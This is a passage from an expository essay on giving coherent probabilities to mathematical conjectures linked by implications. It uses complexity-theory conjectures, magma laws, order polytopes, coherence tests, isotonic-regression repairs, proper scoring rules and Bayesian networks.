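Most of these proofs assume that the conclusion is false and show that the premise is false too. Any proof that A implies B also proves that "not B" implies "not A", so the map doesn't need a separate point for P = NP, which is the same variable as P ≠ NP with true and false switched.

### Finding the cycles

Chaining the nine implications gives 24 in total. For example, SETH implies P ≠ NP through ETH and the statement that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. The map also contains one cycle, in which the SAT statement implies P ≠ NP, P ≠ NP implies that NP-intermediate problems exist, and their existence implies the SAT statement. Proving these three implications makes the three statements equivalent, so the other three of the six ordered pairs need no separate proof. Mathematicians often use such a cycle to prove theorems of the form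 "the following are equivalent".

On a larger map the cycles are hard to see, so a computer has to find them. In graph theory, a *strongly connected component* is a set of points that can all reach each other along arrows and that can't be enlarged. In 1972 Robert Tarjan published an efficient algorithm for finding these components. It follows arrows to new statements for as long as it can, then backs up. It numbers each statement on arrival and puts it on a stack. It also tracks how far back along the stack the arrows from each statement lead. If they lead no further back than the statement itself, that statement and everything above it on the stack form a component, which the algorithm removes from the stack.

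Starting from SETH, the algorithm numbers SETH 1, ETH 2, the SAT statement 3, P ≠ NP 4 and the NP-intermediate statement 5. The only arrow from 5 leads back to 3. None of these last three statements can reach a number lower than 3, so the algorithm removes them as one component. It then removes ETH and SETH as separate components. It starts again at NEXP ≠ coNEXP and finds that each remaining statement is its own component, because its arrows lead only to statements already removed or to others that don't lead back to it. The algorithm handles each point and each arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the map. It follows chains of arrows itself, so it doesn't need step 4, which is for people who want to read the implications off the map.

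Six variables remain. SETH implies ETH, which implies the merged variable, which can keep the name P ≠ NP. NEXP ≠ coNEXP also implies P ≠ NP, both through NP ≠ coNP and through NEXP ≠ EXP.

A merged map never contains a cycle. If arrows led from variable X to variable Y and back, every statement in X would imply every statement in Y and vice versa, so the algorithm would already have put them in one component. The variables therefore form a *partial order*, in which some pairs are ordered and others are not. For example, there is no arrow in either direction between SETH and NEXP ≠ coNEXP, because the person drawing the map has no proof of either implication, though one or both may hold.

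### One researcher's probabilities, and a poll

In 2018 Williams published probabilities for major open problems in complexity theory. He warned that the numbers weren't rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more. Seto reproduces the full table, which contains most of the statements on the map and two others about memory. L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with polynomial memory. L is contained in P, P in NP, and NP in PSPACE.

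| Implication | Probability of the first | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|
| SETH → ETH | 25% | 70% |
| ETH → P ≠ NP | 70% | 80% |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP → NEXP ≠ EXP | 20% | 45% |
| NEXP ≠ EXP → P ≠ NP | 45% | 80% |
| P ≠ NP → P ≠ PSPACE | 80% | 90% |
| P ≠ NP → L ≠ NP | 80% | 95% |

Every row satisfies monotonicity. Williams's table has no entry for NP ≠ coNP, but to be consistent he would have to give it a probability between 20% and 80%, because NEXP ≠ coNEXP (20%) implies NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP (80%). He would also have to give 80% to the claim that NP-intermediate problems exist, because it is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

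His numbers also pass a harder test that involves three statements at once. P ≠ NP implies L ≠ NP. So does P = PSPACE, because NP would then equal PSPACE, which is known to differ from L. The two premises can't both be true, since P = PSPACE would make P and NP equal. Their probabilities therefore add up, and the probability of L ≠ NP must be at least 80% + 10% = 90%. Williams gives it 95%. Checking each arrow in the table separately would miss this limit, so it isn't a complete test of coherence.

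Probabilities can pass these tests and still be wrong. Lance Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, called the 20% that Williams left for P = NP nearly 20 points too high. He was even more surprised by the 80% for NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean that every tautology with a short enough description has a short proof, in suitable senses of "short". Williams defended his numbers to Peterman by saying that new algorithms keep surprising him, while proofs that a task is hard almost always confirm what people expected. His argument for NEXP = coNEXP is that a NEXP machine could prove "no" answers if it were given the number of inputs of a given length that have the answer "yes". It could guess all of those inputs along with their proofs, check that the count matches, and conclude that every other input is a "no". He thinks a NEXP machine might be able to compute the count itself. Fortnow could raise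 NEXP ≠ coNEXP to 90% and P ≠ NP to 99%, and his numbers would fit the known implications as well as Williams's do.

Poll shares can violate monotonicity if they are read as probabilities, because a statement can get more votes than one it implies. William Gasarch has asked researchers three times whether P = NP. The share answering that they differ was 61% in his 2002 report, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, according to Gasarch in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. In the last poll, 90.9% said that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, meaning logic circuits, one for each input length, whose size grows polynomially. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be turned into such circuits, so the circuit claim implies P ≠ NP, yet it got a larger share of the votes.

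This is mostly because 124 people answered the first question and 99 answered the second. Of those 99, 91 (91.9%) believed that P ≠ NP, so within this group the shares are in the right order. Two of the 99 did contradict the implication, by answering that P = NP and that SAT has no such circuits. Gasarch thinks they were confused.

The shares still aren't probabilities, because a vote from someone 55% sure counts as much as one from someone 99% sure. Gasarch reports that many respondents were far less confident about the circuits than about P ≠ NP, yet the two shares differ by only one percentage point. The poll's format matters too. In 2002, 22% answered that they didn't know, but nobody did in 2019, when Gasarch used an online form with "yes" and "no" boxes. He suspects people felt obliged to tick one.

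### The same construction for every sentence

Logicians apply this construction to all the sentences of a language at once, putting two sentences in the same class when the base theory proves that each implies the other. The result is the *Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra* of the theory, named after the Polish logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski.

The equivalence classes form an algebra because "and", "or" and "not" work on them. For example, Goldbach's conjecture and its three-prime version belong to the same class, and joining either one to the twin prime conjecture with "and" gives equivalent statements, so "and" is well defined on classes. One class lies below another when its members imply the other's members. The theorems of the base theory form the top class, and the sentences it refutes form the bottom class.

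A coherent probability assignment gives each of these classes a number. The top class gets 1, and the disjunction of two mutually exclusive classes gets the sum of their probabilities. Equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability, because they belong to the same class.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its algebra is infinite, and there is always another class between any class and a higher one. For any conjecture the axioms don't refute, there is a strictly stronger one they don't refute either. A finite map can therefore include only some of the classes.

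Using the algebra also requires more knowledge than any reasoner has, because it puts two sentences in the same class whenever a proof of their equivalence exists, even if nobody has found it. In the algebra of ordinary set theory, Fermat's Last Theorem was in the same class as 1+1=2 long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the mid-1990s, but someone drawing an implication graph in 1980 had to give it a separate point. Such a graph may therefore have several points for a single class in the algebra, and two of them merge when somebody finds the missing proof.

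A reasoner should merge only statements *known* to be equivalent. Merging all statements that have the same truth value would leave only two classes, the true and the false, and the reasoner would have to know the answer to every question before drawing the map. Merging by provable equivalence also leaves just these two classes if the theory is complete, which means that it proves or refutes every sentence. The ten claims about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi fall into two such classes, but a reasoner who can't compute the digit doesn't know which claim belongs in which class, and so needs a separate point on the map for each claim.

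### A map with 22 million pairs

The largest map of this kind comes from algebra. A *magma* is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that has to hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online collaboration that Terence Tao and others began in September 2024 to find out which of these laws imply which. They finished in April 2025. More than fifty people contributed, and Lean checked the proofs.

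A law is true of some magmas and false of others, so the corresponding conjecture is that a particular magma, about which the reasoner knows little, satisfies the law. If one law implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first for any such magma.

The 4,694 laws form 22,028,942 ordered pairs. About 37% of the implications are true, but the participants needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of them. The others follow by chaining, or by duality, which means swapping the two operands of every operation in both laws. The participants also formalised 586,925 refutations and derived the other failures in the same way. For example, if B implies C but A doesn't, then A can't imply B.

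Many proofs of implications came from automated theorem provers, and some came from simple patterns. For example, if a law has x alone on the left side and no x on the right, the right side stays the same when x changes, so the magma has only one element. A magma that satisfies the first law but not the second refutes an implication, and one small multiplication table can refute many at once. A couple of dozen refutations needed much more delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

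Merging the equivalent laws leaves 1,415 classes and reduces the number of ordered pairs from 22 million to about 2 million. The largest class contains 1,496 laws, all equivalent to x = y, the law that there is only one element. It can be hard to tell that a law belongs to this class. Bolan and colleagues mention the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), which people have proved to be a member only with the help of computers. Someone without such a proof could reasonably treat it as a separate law.

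A missing arrow on this map means that the implication has been shown to be unprovable. This is not true of the complexity theory map, which has no arrow from P ≠ NP to SETH even though nobody has shown that set theory cannot prove that implication.

A follow-up, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), adds the associative law to the base theory. One of its theorems derives law 4 from laws 3 and 56 together with associativity. An arrow can start at only one point, so a map that includes this result needs an extra point for "laws 3 and 56 both hold". The same method works for any theorem with several unproved premises.

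### When merging is a mistake

Sometimes two statements are equivalent only over a stronger theory than the one the reasoner has chosen. Let BPP be the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time using coin flips, with a small chance of error. If P = BPP, as most experts in Gasarch's poll believe, then P ≠ NP is equivalent to "NP is not contained in BPP". But nobody has proved that P = BPP, and without that assumption the statement about BPP is only known to imply P ≠ NP. The converse is open, so the map should have two points and one arrow.

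If A and B are equivalent whenever C holds, their truth values can differ only when C is false, so P(A) and P(B) differ by at most 1 − P(C). For example, if two statements are equivalent assuming P = BPP, a reasoner who gives P = BPP a probability of 95% can assign them probabilities up to five percentage points apart. The same limit applies when the doubt is about whether a proof of equivalence is correct, with C as the claim that the statements are equivalent. Merging them into one variable may then be a fair approximation, but it assumes that C is certain, and this assumption should be recorded next to the merged variable.

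Bolan and colleagues found 820 implications that hold for every finite magma but fail for some infinite one. They couldn't settle two further candidates, which are mirror images of each other. The 820 implications belong on the map only if the base theory assumes that magmas are finite.

Whether two statements are equivalent also depends on the logic. In classical logic, "an algorithm exists" is equivalent to "it is impossible that no algorithm exists". In constructive logic, a proof that something exists has to provide a way to find it, and the second statement doesn't imply the first. A reasoner who cares about having the algorithm shouldn't merge the two. Donald Knuth noted in his answer to Gasarch that for certain families of graphs, we know that a polynomial-time test for membership exists, but in all except a few cases we don't know what the test is. The rules of probability in the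 previous sections are also classical, since they divide the cases for A into those where B is true and those where B is false.

A more common mistake is to merge two statements when only one has been proven to imply the other. Williams told Peterman that a sufficiently faster algorithm for edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another) would also give a faster algorithm for SAT. So SETH implies that the textbook algorithm for edit distance is close to the best possible. Edit distance could still be as hard as it looks if SETH were false, but the two claims can seem equivalent because people so often use SETH to explain why such algorithms are hard to improve.

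A translation between two problems that makes the input longer by a constant factor can preserve ETH but not SETH. Suppose an algorithm turns each n-variable instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with 10n variables. If X needs 2^(δn) steps for some positive δ, then Y needs about 2^(δm/10) steps for an instance with m variables. The new rate, δ/10, is still positive, so a claim like ETH, that some positive rate is necessary, carries over from X to Y. SETH is about a rate of exactly 1, which becomes 0.1, so it doesn't carry over. As Seto explains, a usual proof of NP-completeness lets the size grow polynomially, while equivalences for SETH let it grow only from n to n + o(n). Marek Cygan and colleagues proved such equivalences for several problems, including Hitting Set, where the task is to find a small set that shares an element with every set in a given collection. The corresponding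 claim about Hitting Set can therefore share a variable with SETH in the probability model.

### Equivalent statements that don't sound equivalent

Some people object to merging because equivalent statements can differ in how convincing they are. A reader commenting on Fortnow's post gave the example of NP-intermediate problems. Nobody has proved that a natural problem is NP-intermediate, so an unsuspecting person could easily vote that no NP-intermediate problems exist. The same person might be sure that P ≠ NP, which contradicts that vote because, by Ladner's theorem, NP-intermediate problems exist if P ≠ NP.

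The commenter concludes that a conjecture's power to convince depends on its equivalent reformulations. This reasonably describes how people come to believe conjectures, but equivalent formulations are either all true or all false, so evidence about one applies equally to the others. If the lack of known intermediate problems were a good reason to doubt that they exist, anyone who knows Ladner's theorem would have to count it equally against P ≠ NP.

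In this case it is a poor reason. As another commenter replied, a proof that some problem is NP-intermediate would also prove P ≠ NP, so the lack of proved examples shows only that P ≠ NP is still open. The first commenter's word "natural" also matters, because Ladner's problem is artificial, and his theorem doesn't derive the stronger claim "a natural problem is NP-intermediate" from P ≠ NP. Two equivalent statements may seem to differ partly because someone has silently replaced one of them with a different claim.

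Equivalent formulations can also differ in usefulness. Williams told Peterman that the truth of SETH is almost irrelevant to him, because believing it to be false gives him good ideas. Similarly, someone looking for a proof may get much further with one version of a conjecture than with another. It is therefore useful to list every formulation beside the merged variable, along with the evidence that each one brought to mind. The formulations should still have the same probability, because a share in one pays out exactly when a share in any other does.

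## Checking a set of probabilities and repairing it

Williams's probabilities were consistent with every arrow on the complexity map, but they also had to pass a test involving three statements at once. Checking the arrows is enough when all the known relations are implications between listed statements, none of them negated, because any probabilities that obey the two rules are then coherent. A truth assignment counts as possible here unless a known relation rules it out, so the check doesn't require logical omniscience.

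The proof builds a suitable distribution from one random number.

1. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Call each statement true if U is at most its probability. A statement with probability 0.7 then comes out true in 70% of draws.
3. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), so any U that is low enough to make A true also makes B true. No draw makes A true and B false.
4. Equivalent statements have the same probability, so they always come out alike.

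Every draw therefore gives a possible truth assignment, and every statement comes out true with its assigned probability, which is what coherence requires.

Here is the resulting distribution for the five variables on the map to which Williams gave probabilities.

| U | Statements that come out true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.20 | all five | 0.20 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | SETH, ETH, NEXP ≠ EXP, P ≠ NP | 0.05 |
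| 0.25 to 0.45 | ETH, NEXP ≠ EXP, P ≠ NP | 0.20 |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | ETH, P ≠ NP | 0.25 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | P ≠ NP | 0.10 |
| above 0.80 | none | 0.20 |

The table proves that the five numbers are coherent, but it isn't a sensible set of beliefs. It makes SETH true whenever NEXP ≠ coNEXP is true, although nobody has proved that implication.

### The order polytope

The same result has a geometric form. A list of n probabilities is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and each implication cuts away part of the cube. Stanley (1986), in *Two Poset Polytopes*, calls what remains the *order polytope* (a polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions). If the only statements are A and B, and A implies B, the cube is a square and the order polytope is a triangle with corners (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The missing corner, (1,0), is the case where A is true and B is false.

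Stanley shows that the corners of the order polytope are exactly the truth assignments closed under implication, meaning that whenever a statement is true, so is everything it implies. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so if we read the weights as probabilities, every point of the order polytope comes from a distribution over these truth assignments.

Stanley also divides the polytope into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts), one for each ranking of the statements that agrees with the arrows. Each corner of a simplex is a set of true statements, and these sets are nested, each containing the next. The rows of the table are nested in the same way, and drawing the random number U amounts to picking a corner of the simplex that contains Williams's numbers.

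All the simplices have the same volume, so one can measure how demanding a map is by the fraction of rankings that agree with its arrows. For the five statements, 6 of the 120 rankings agree, so five numbers picked at random would pass only 5% of the time. Of the 32 truth assignments, 10 are closed under implication.

Each flat side of the polytope corresponds to an inequality that has to be checked. The five statements give seven of these. Four come from the direct arrows, two require SETH and NEXP ≠ coNEXP to have probability at least 0, and one requires P ≠ NP to have probability at most 1. The other inequalities follow from these seven, so a person checking the map can ignore the chained arrows.

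### Where checking pairs fails

Suppose someone gives probability 0.5 to each of three claims about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi: that it is at most 2, that it is 3, 4 or 5, and that it is 6, 7 or 8. Each claim implies that the others are false, so monotonicity requires each probability to be at most 1 minus either of the others. Every pair passes, because 0.5 is at most 1 − 0.5. But at most one of the three claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and they add up to 1.5.

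The proof with U doesn't apply because the implications have negated conclusions. If U is below 0.5, all three claims are true at once. Williams's table has a similar relation, since P = PSPACE implies L ≠ NP. He gave P ≠ PSPACE 90% and L ≠ NP 95%, so any U above 0.95 would make both false, which is impossible. His two numbers are still coherent because they can come from a different distribution, in which L ≠ NP is true whenever P = PSPACE.

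The pairwise rules leave a region with a corner at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A corner can't be an average of other points in the region, so this one isn't a mixture of truth assignments. In *The Polytope of Probability Functions on a Finite Poset*, Snellman (2025) studied a closely related setting, the probabilities that x comes before y in an unknown ranking. These are subject to order rules and to the rule that the probabilities of "x before y" and "y before x" add up to 1. The order rules alone give an order polytope, whose corners are all truth assignments, but adding the rule about opposites produced a fractional corner for a partial order on eight elements, a result he found somewhat surprising.

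Conjunctions can also have inconsistent probabilities even when every arrow is respected. A map might contain a point for "A and B" because some theorem needs both premises, with arrows from it to A and to B. Probabilities of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for "A and B" respect both arrows, but if A and B each have probability 0.9, "A and B" must have probability at least 0.8.

### The general test

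To test coherence in general, list every possible truth assignment and look for a weight for each one such that

- no weight is negative,
- the weights add up to 1, and
- for each statement A, the weights of the assignments that make A true add up to P(A).

Such weights are the joint distribution that coherence requires. The conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so finding the weights is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently. For the three claims about pi, each possible assignment makes exactly one claim true, or none if the digit is 9. Each of the three assignments that make a claim true would need weight 0.5, so the weights would add up to at least 1.5 instead of 1.

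If no suitable weights exist, there is a set of bets on which the reasoner is certain to lose money. Hess and Levine (2024) derive this from Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. In the pi example, the bookmaker charges the reasoner 50 cents for a share in each of the three claims, and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. The bookmaker collects $1.50 and pays out at most $1.

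The difficulty is that the list of truth assignments can be very long. Twenty statements can have 1,048,576 assignments, and sixty can have more than 10¹⁸. Good software avoids listing them all, but no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether any distribution fits a set of probabilities and logical relations is called *probabilistic satisfiability*, and it is NP-complete.

Checking coherence is at least as hard as SAT, because assigning probability 1 to a logical formula is coherent exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true. The problem is also in NP, because a "yes" answer has a short proof. For n statements, the linear program has n + 1 equations, so if it has a solution, it has one with at most n + 1 nonzero weights. Those truth assignments and their weights can be checked quickly. A fast general test for coherence therefore exists exactly when P ≠ NP,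 one of the conjectures on the map, is false.

### Cheaper tests

Testing only some of the consequences of coherence saves time, and the simplest test is to check the arrows. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, describes a stronger test. He considers a graph in which someone has hidden a large clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other. The graph determines whether point 17 belongs to the clique, but finding out may take far too long. An observer with limited time might start with a probability equal to the clique's share of all the points and raise it a little if point 17 has unusually many neighbours.

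Barak wants such estimates to be consistent with whatever the observer can infer efficiently. If points 17 and 27 aren't joined, for example, the probability that both belong to the clique must be 0. In the version he favours, called *sum of squares*, the observer estimates the values of simple polynomials. The estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, and the estimate of a square can't be negative.

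To apply this to statements, let a be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and define b and c in the same way. The product ab is 1 only when A and B are both true, so its estimate serves as the probability of "A and B". Each variable is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square (a² = a).

If A implies B, then ab = a, and (b − a)² equals b − a. The estimate of a square can't be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B), which is monotonicity again. If A, B and C exclude one another, then ab, ac and bc are all 0, and (1 − a − b − c)² equals 1 − a − b − c. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the estimate of this square is −0.5, so the test detects the error that the pairwise rules missed.

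With squares this simple, testing 20 statements requires estimates for the 20 statements and their 190 pairs, rather than weights for a million truth assignments. Higher-degree polynomials make the test stricter but slower.

The test rejects only incoherent estimates, but it may not catch them all. Barak's term for estimates that pass is "distribution-like object", and the usual name is now *pseudo-distribution*. He and five colleagues showed that such estimates can describe a hidden clique in a random graph that doesn't contain one. He compares this to asking for the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. A reasoner with unlimited time would reject the estimates, but Barak is interested in observers who can't tell that the clique is missing.

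### The nearest coherent probabilities

A reasoner whose probabilities fail a test has to change some of them. A natural repair is to choose the coherent assignment nearest to the original. With squared distance, this means minimising the sum of the squared changes. Hess and Levine prove that there is exactly one nearest assignment for squared distance and for a wide class of other measures. In the pi example, the repair changes the probability of each of the three claims from 0.5 to 1/3.

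If the only relations are implications, statisticians call this repair *isotonic regression*. On a chain, where each statement implies the next, the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm carries it out:

1. Start at the strongest statement and move along the chain, treating each probability as a block of its own.
2. If a block has a higher value than the block after it, pool the two and give every statement in them the average of the original probabilities.
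3. Compare the pooled block with the one before it, and pool again if they are out of order.
4. Continue to the end of the chain.

In the chain 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, the first two numbers are out of order, so the algorithm pools them at their average, 0.6. The third number is already 0.6, so the result is 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, and the squared changes add up to 0.02. Sorting the numbers into 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or raising them all to 0.7 would also satisfy monotonicity, but the squared changes would add up to 0.06 and 0.05, respectively.

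The chain 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 shows why step 3 is necessary. Averaging the last two numbers gives 0.35, which is below the 0.5 before them, so all three are averaged and become 0.4.

Pooling works because two neighbours that start out of order must end up equal in the nearest repair. Suppose they start at 0.7 and 0.5, and a repair puts the first strictly below the second. Then either the first is now below 0.7 or the second is above 0.5. At least one of them could move slightly back toward its original value without breaking the order, so the repair wasn't the nearest.

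On a map with branches, the reasoner needs a more general method, but the problem is still easy because the only constraints are the arrows. For example, suppose A and B each imply C, and A, B and C have probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The repair moves A and C to 0.65 and leaves B at 0.2.

### Merged variables

Several people may have given probabilities for equivalent statements that are now merged into one variable. Suppose P ≠ NP got 0.8, the claim that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm got 0.9, and the claim that NP-intermediate problems exist got 0.4. If the repair minimizes squared distance, the merged variable starts at their average, 0.7, and has a weight of 3 in any later pooling. If ETH has a probability of 0.75 and a weight of 1, its probability is too high, because ETH implies P ≠ NP and so can't be more probable. Pooling gives both variables (0.75 + 3 × 0.7)/4, or about 0.71.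 With equal weights the result would be 0.725.

The average depends on the measure of distance. Hess and Levine also consider a measure based on the logarithmic score, under which one averages the logarithms of the odds. The three estimates then combine to 0.74 rather than 0.70, because this measure gives more influence to probabilities near 0 or 1.

A weight of 3 makes sense if three people judged the matter separately. If one person wrote down the same opinion in three wordings, it should count once, or anybody could make a conjecture's probability harder to change by listing trivial reformulations of the conjecture. Hess and Levine discuss the same problem for experts who each give several coherent probabilities. A meteorologist who says that the chance of clouds is 70% adds no information by saying that the chance of sun is 30%, so the second statement shouldn't affect how one combines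 her forecast with other people's. Simply minimising the distance over all the stated numbers doesn't meet this condition.

### Why the repair improves the score in every possible case

One can defend the repair without appealing to bets by scoring the probabilities once the truth is known. The *Brier score* of a probability is its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. It is a *proper* score, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes that a statement has probability 0.6. The expected score is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the score were plain distance instead, exaggerating to 0.65 would improve the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47.

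Predd and colleagues prove that, for every continuous proper score, any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set that scores strictly better in every possible case. If a set is already coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case. The coherent set nearest to an incoherent one scores strictly better than it in every case, as long as the measure of distance matches the score.

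In the betting argument, A implies B, but A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. The nearest coherent assignment gives both 0.5.

| Outcome | Penalty at 0.6 and 0.4 | Penalty at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B true, A false | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.50 |
| A and B both false | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.50 |

The original numbers would have a lower penalty than the repaired ones (0.32 against 0.50) if A were true and B false, but the proof that A implies B rules out that case.

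The reason is geometric. Each possible outcome is a corner of the coherent region, and the total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the reasoner's probabilities to the corner for the true outcome. Because the region is convex, moving from a point outside it to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point of the region, including all the corners. The squared distance to each corner falls by at least the square of the distance moved. Here the square of the distance moved is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which equals the gain in the first and last rows.

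Other proper scores use a different measure in place of squared distance, which can change the repair. For the chain 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, the logarithmic score changes all three probabilities to about 0.603, whereas squared distance gives 0.6.

The scoring argument and the betting argument rule out the same probabilities. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes the two criteria of coherence as equivalent. The scoring argument has the advantage of not requiring the reasoner to accept any bets, but it still assumes that a proper score is a good measure of accuracy.

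The theorem gives a reason to replace incoherent probabilities, but it allows many replacements and doesn't show that the nearest one is best. In another example from Predd and colleagues, A implies B and a forecaster gives them 0.95 and 0.55. The nearest repair is 0.75 for both, but a forecast of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B also scores better than the original in all three cases.

### Measuring incoherence

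The distance to the nearest coherent assignment also measures how incoherent the original was. It is 0.02 for the pair above and about 0.083 for the three claims about pi.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses betting losses instead, and proposes the measure for evaluating and training language models without knowing the right answers. The measure is the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by the total size of the bets, counting each one-dollar share as a bet of size 1. For the pair, the guaranteed profit is 20 cents on two shares, or 0.1 per share. For the three claims, it is 50 cents on three shares, or about 0.17. A linear program can compute the measure, but it needs the full list of possible truth assignments, so it becomes slow in the same way as the general test.

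Both measures are zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. They depend on which relations are known, so a reasoner's score can rise from zero when someone proves a new implication.

### When one judgment is better than the other

The nearest repair ignores how the reasoner arrived at each probability. Suppose the reasoner gave A 0.6 after studying it for years and gave B 0.4 because it looked unfamiliar. Moving both by 0.1 discards part of a careful judgment because of a hasty one. It would be more sensible to mostly raise B, or to mostly lower A if B was the carefully studied statement.

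The usual remedy is to multiply each squared change by a weight. If A has weight 9 and B has weight 1, both move to 0.58. Predd and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when each statement has its own proper score, which covers weighted scores. The weighted penalty therefore falls in every possible case, but the unweighted penalty can rise. If both statements turn out false, for example, it rises from 0.52 to about 0.67. Using these weights therefore means accepting that errors about A matter more than errors about B.

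How to choose the weights is less clear. Hess and Levine have an answer for repeatable events, where each expert reports how often an event happened in a number of independent trials. With one of their logarithmic measures, using the number of trials as the weight gives the coherent probabilities that make the observations most likely. On a chain of implications, this amounts to pooling by weighted averages. A conjecture has no trials to count, so its weight is another judgment, often a vague one.

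Even a rough weight is probably better than treating all the numbers as equally reliable by default. A reasoner who remembers why they chose 0.6 and 0.4 should reconsider those reasons first, then use the formula to resolve any remaining inconsistency. Someone with a full joint distribution can also condition on the new implication, which generally gives a different answer from the formula.

### Coherent and still wrong

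The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Suppose A implies B, both are false, and a reasoner gives A probability 0.95 and B 0.94. The repair moves both to 0.945, which lowers the total penalty by 0.00005, from 1.78610 to 1.78605 out of a possible 2. A second reasoner who gave A 0.05 and B 0.04 would be just as incoherent by the squared-distance measure but far more accurate, with a penalty of 0.0041.

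The repair can also make an individual probability worse. If A is true, lowering its probability from 0.6 to 0.5 moves it further from the truth, and only the larger gain on B makes up for this. The repair is therefore not guaranteed to help someone who cares only about A.

Pooling also doesn't remove an error that all the judgments share. If small cases mislead everyone into overestimating the probabilities of a family of conjectures, the averages will be too high. Andrews points out more generally that a system's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still terrible. The repair uses only the original numbers, their weights and the known relations, so it can't add evidence about whether the conjectures are true.

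## Building a probabilistic model over the merged statements

Williams gave SETH a probability of 25% and NEXP ≠ coNEXP a probability of 20%. These numbers don't determine how confident he should be of SETH if somebody proved NEXP ≠ coNEXP. In the distribution that used one random number U, SETH is true whenever NEXP ≠ coNEXP is, so its probability would rise to 100%. Another distribution gives each statement the same probability as before but never makes these two true together, so the probability of SETH would fall to 0%. Every probability in between is also coherent.

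When A implies B, P(A) and P(B) fix the joint distribution, because only three truth assignments are possible and the two numbers determine the probability of each. For other pairs, and for larger groups, the reasoner has to specify more than the individual probabilities. They could give every truth assignment a probability, but even twenty statements can have too many assignments for anyone to hold an opinion about each.

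### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* describes a joint distribution with far fewer numbers. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables without forming a cycle. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a *parent* of Y. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a whole truth assignment is the product of the table entries that apply to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed these networks, describes the arrows as causal influences, but the arithmetic also works for conjectures, which don't cause one another.

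If Polignac's conjecture (A) is the parent and the twin prime conjecture (B) is the child, the table for B must have P(B given A) = 1, because A implies B. The reasoner can choose the other two numbers, P(A) and P(B given not A). With P(A) = 0.80 and P(B given not A) = 0.6, the probability is 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 that both are true, 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 that only B is true, and 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 that neither is true. These are the invented numbers from the first section.

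Monotonicity now holds automatically. Adding up the cases in which B is true gives

P(B) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A).

The last term can't be negative, so P(B) ≥ P(A) whatever the reasoner chooses. If B has other parents, the reasoner can guarantee the same inequality by entering 1 in every row of B's table where A is true.

The arrow can also run from B to A, making B the parent. The reasoner then sets P(A given not B) = 0 and chooses P(B) and P(A given B). P(A) is the product of the two chosen numbers, so it can't exceed P(B). For two statements, both directions can produce the same distributions, so the reasoner can use whichever is more convenient.

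With more statements, the direction of the arrows matters because a missing arrow is also an assumption. Two variables in a network are independent if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, or to both from a common source, even if both have arrows to the same child. On the complexity map, ETH and NEXP ≠ EXP each imply P ≠ NP. If the reasoner copies the implication graph as a network, ETH (70%) and NEXP ≠ EXP (45%) become independent, and the chance that at least one of them is true is 1 − 0.30 × 0.55 = 83.5%. P ≠ NP must then have a probability of at least 83.5%, which rules out Williams's 80%. His numbers were coherent, and the conflict comes from the unintended independence assumption.

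Reversing the arrows avoids this:

| Variable | Parent | Probability if the parent is true | Probability if the parent is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | none | 0.80 overall | |
| ETH | P ≠ NP | 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 | 0 |
| SETH | ETH | 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.357 | 0 |
| NEXP ≠ EXP | P ≠ NP | 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.563 | 0 |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP | NEXP ≠ EXP | 0.20/0.45 ≈ 0.444 | 0 |

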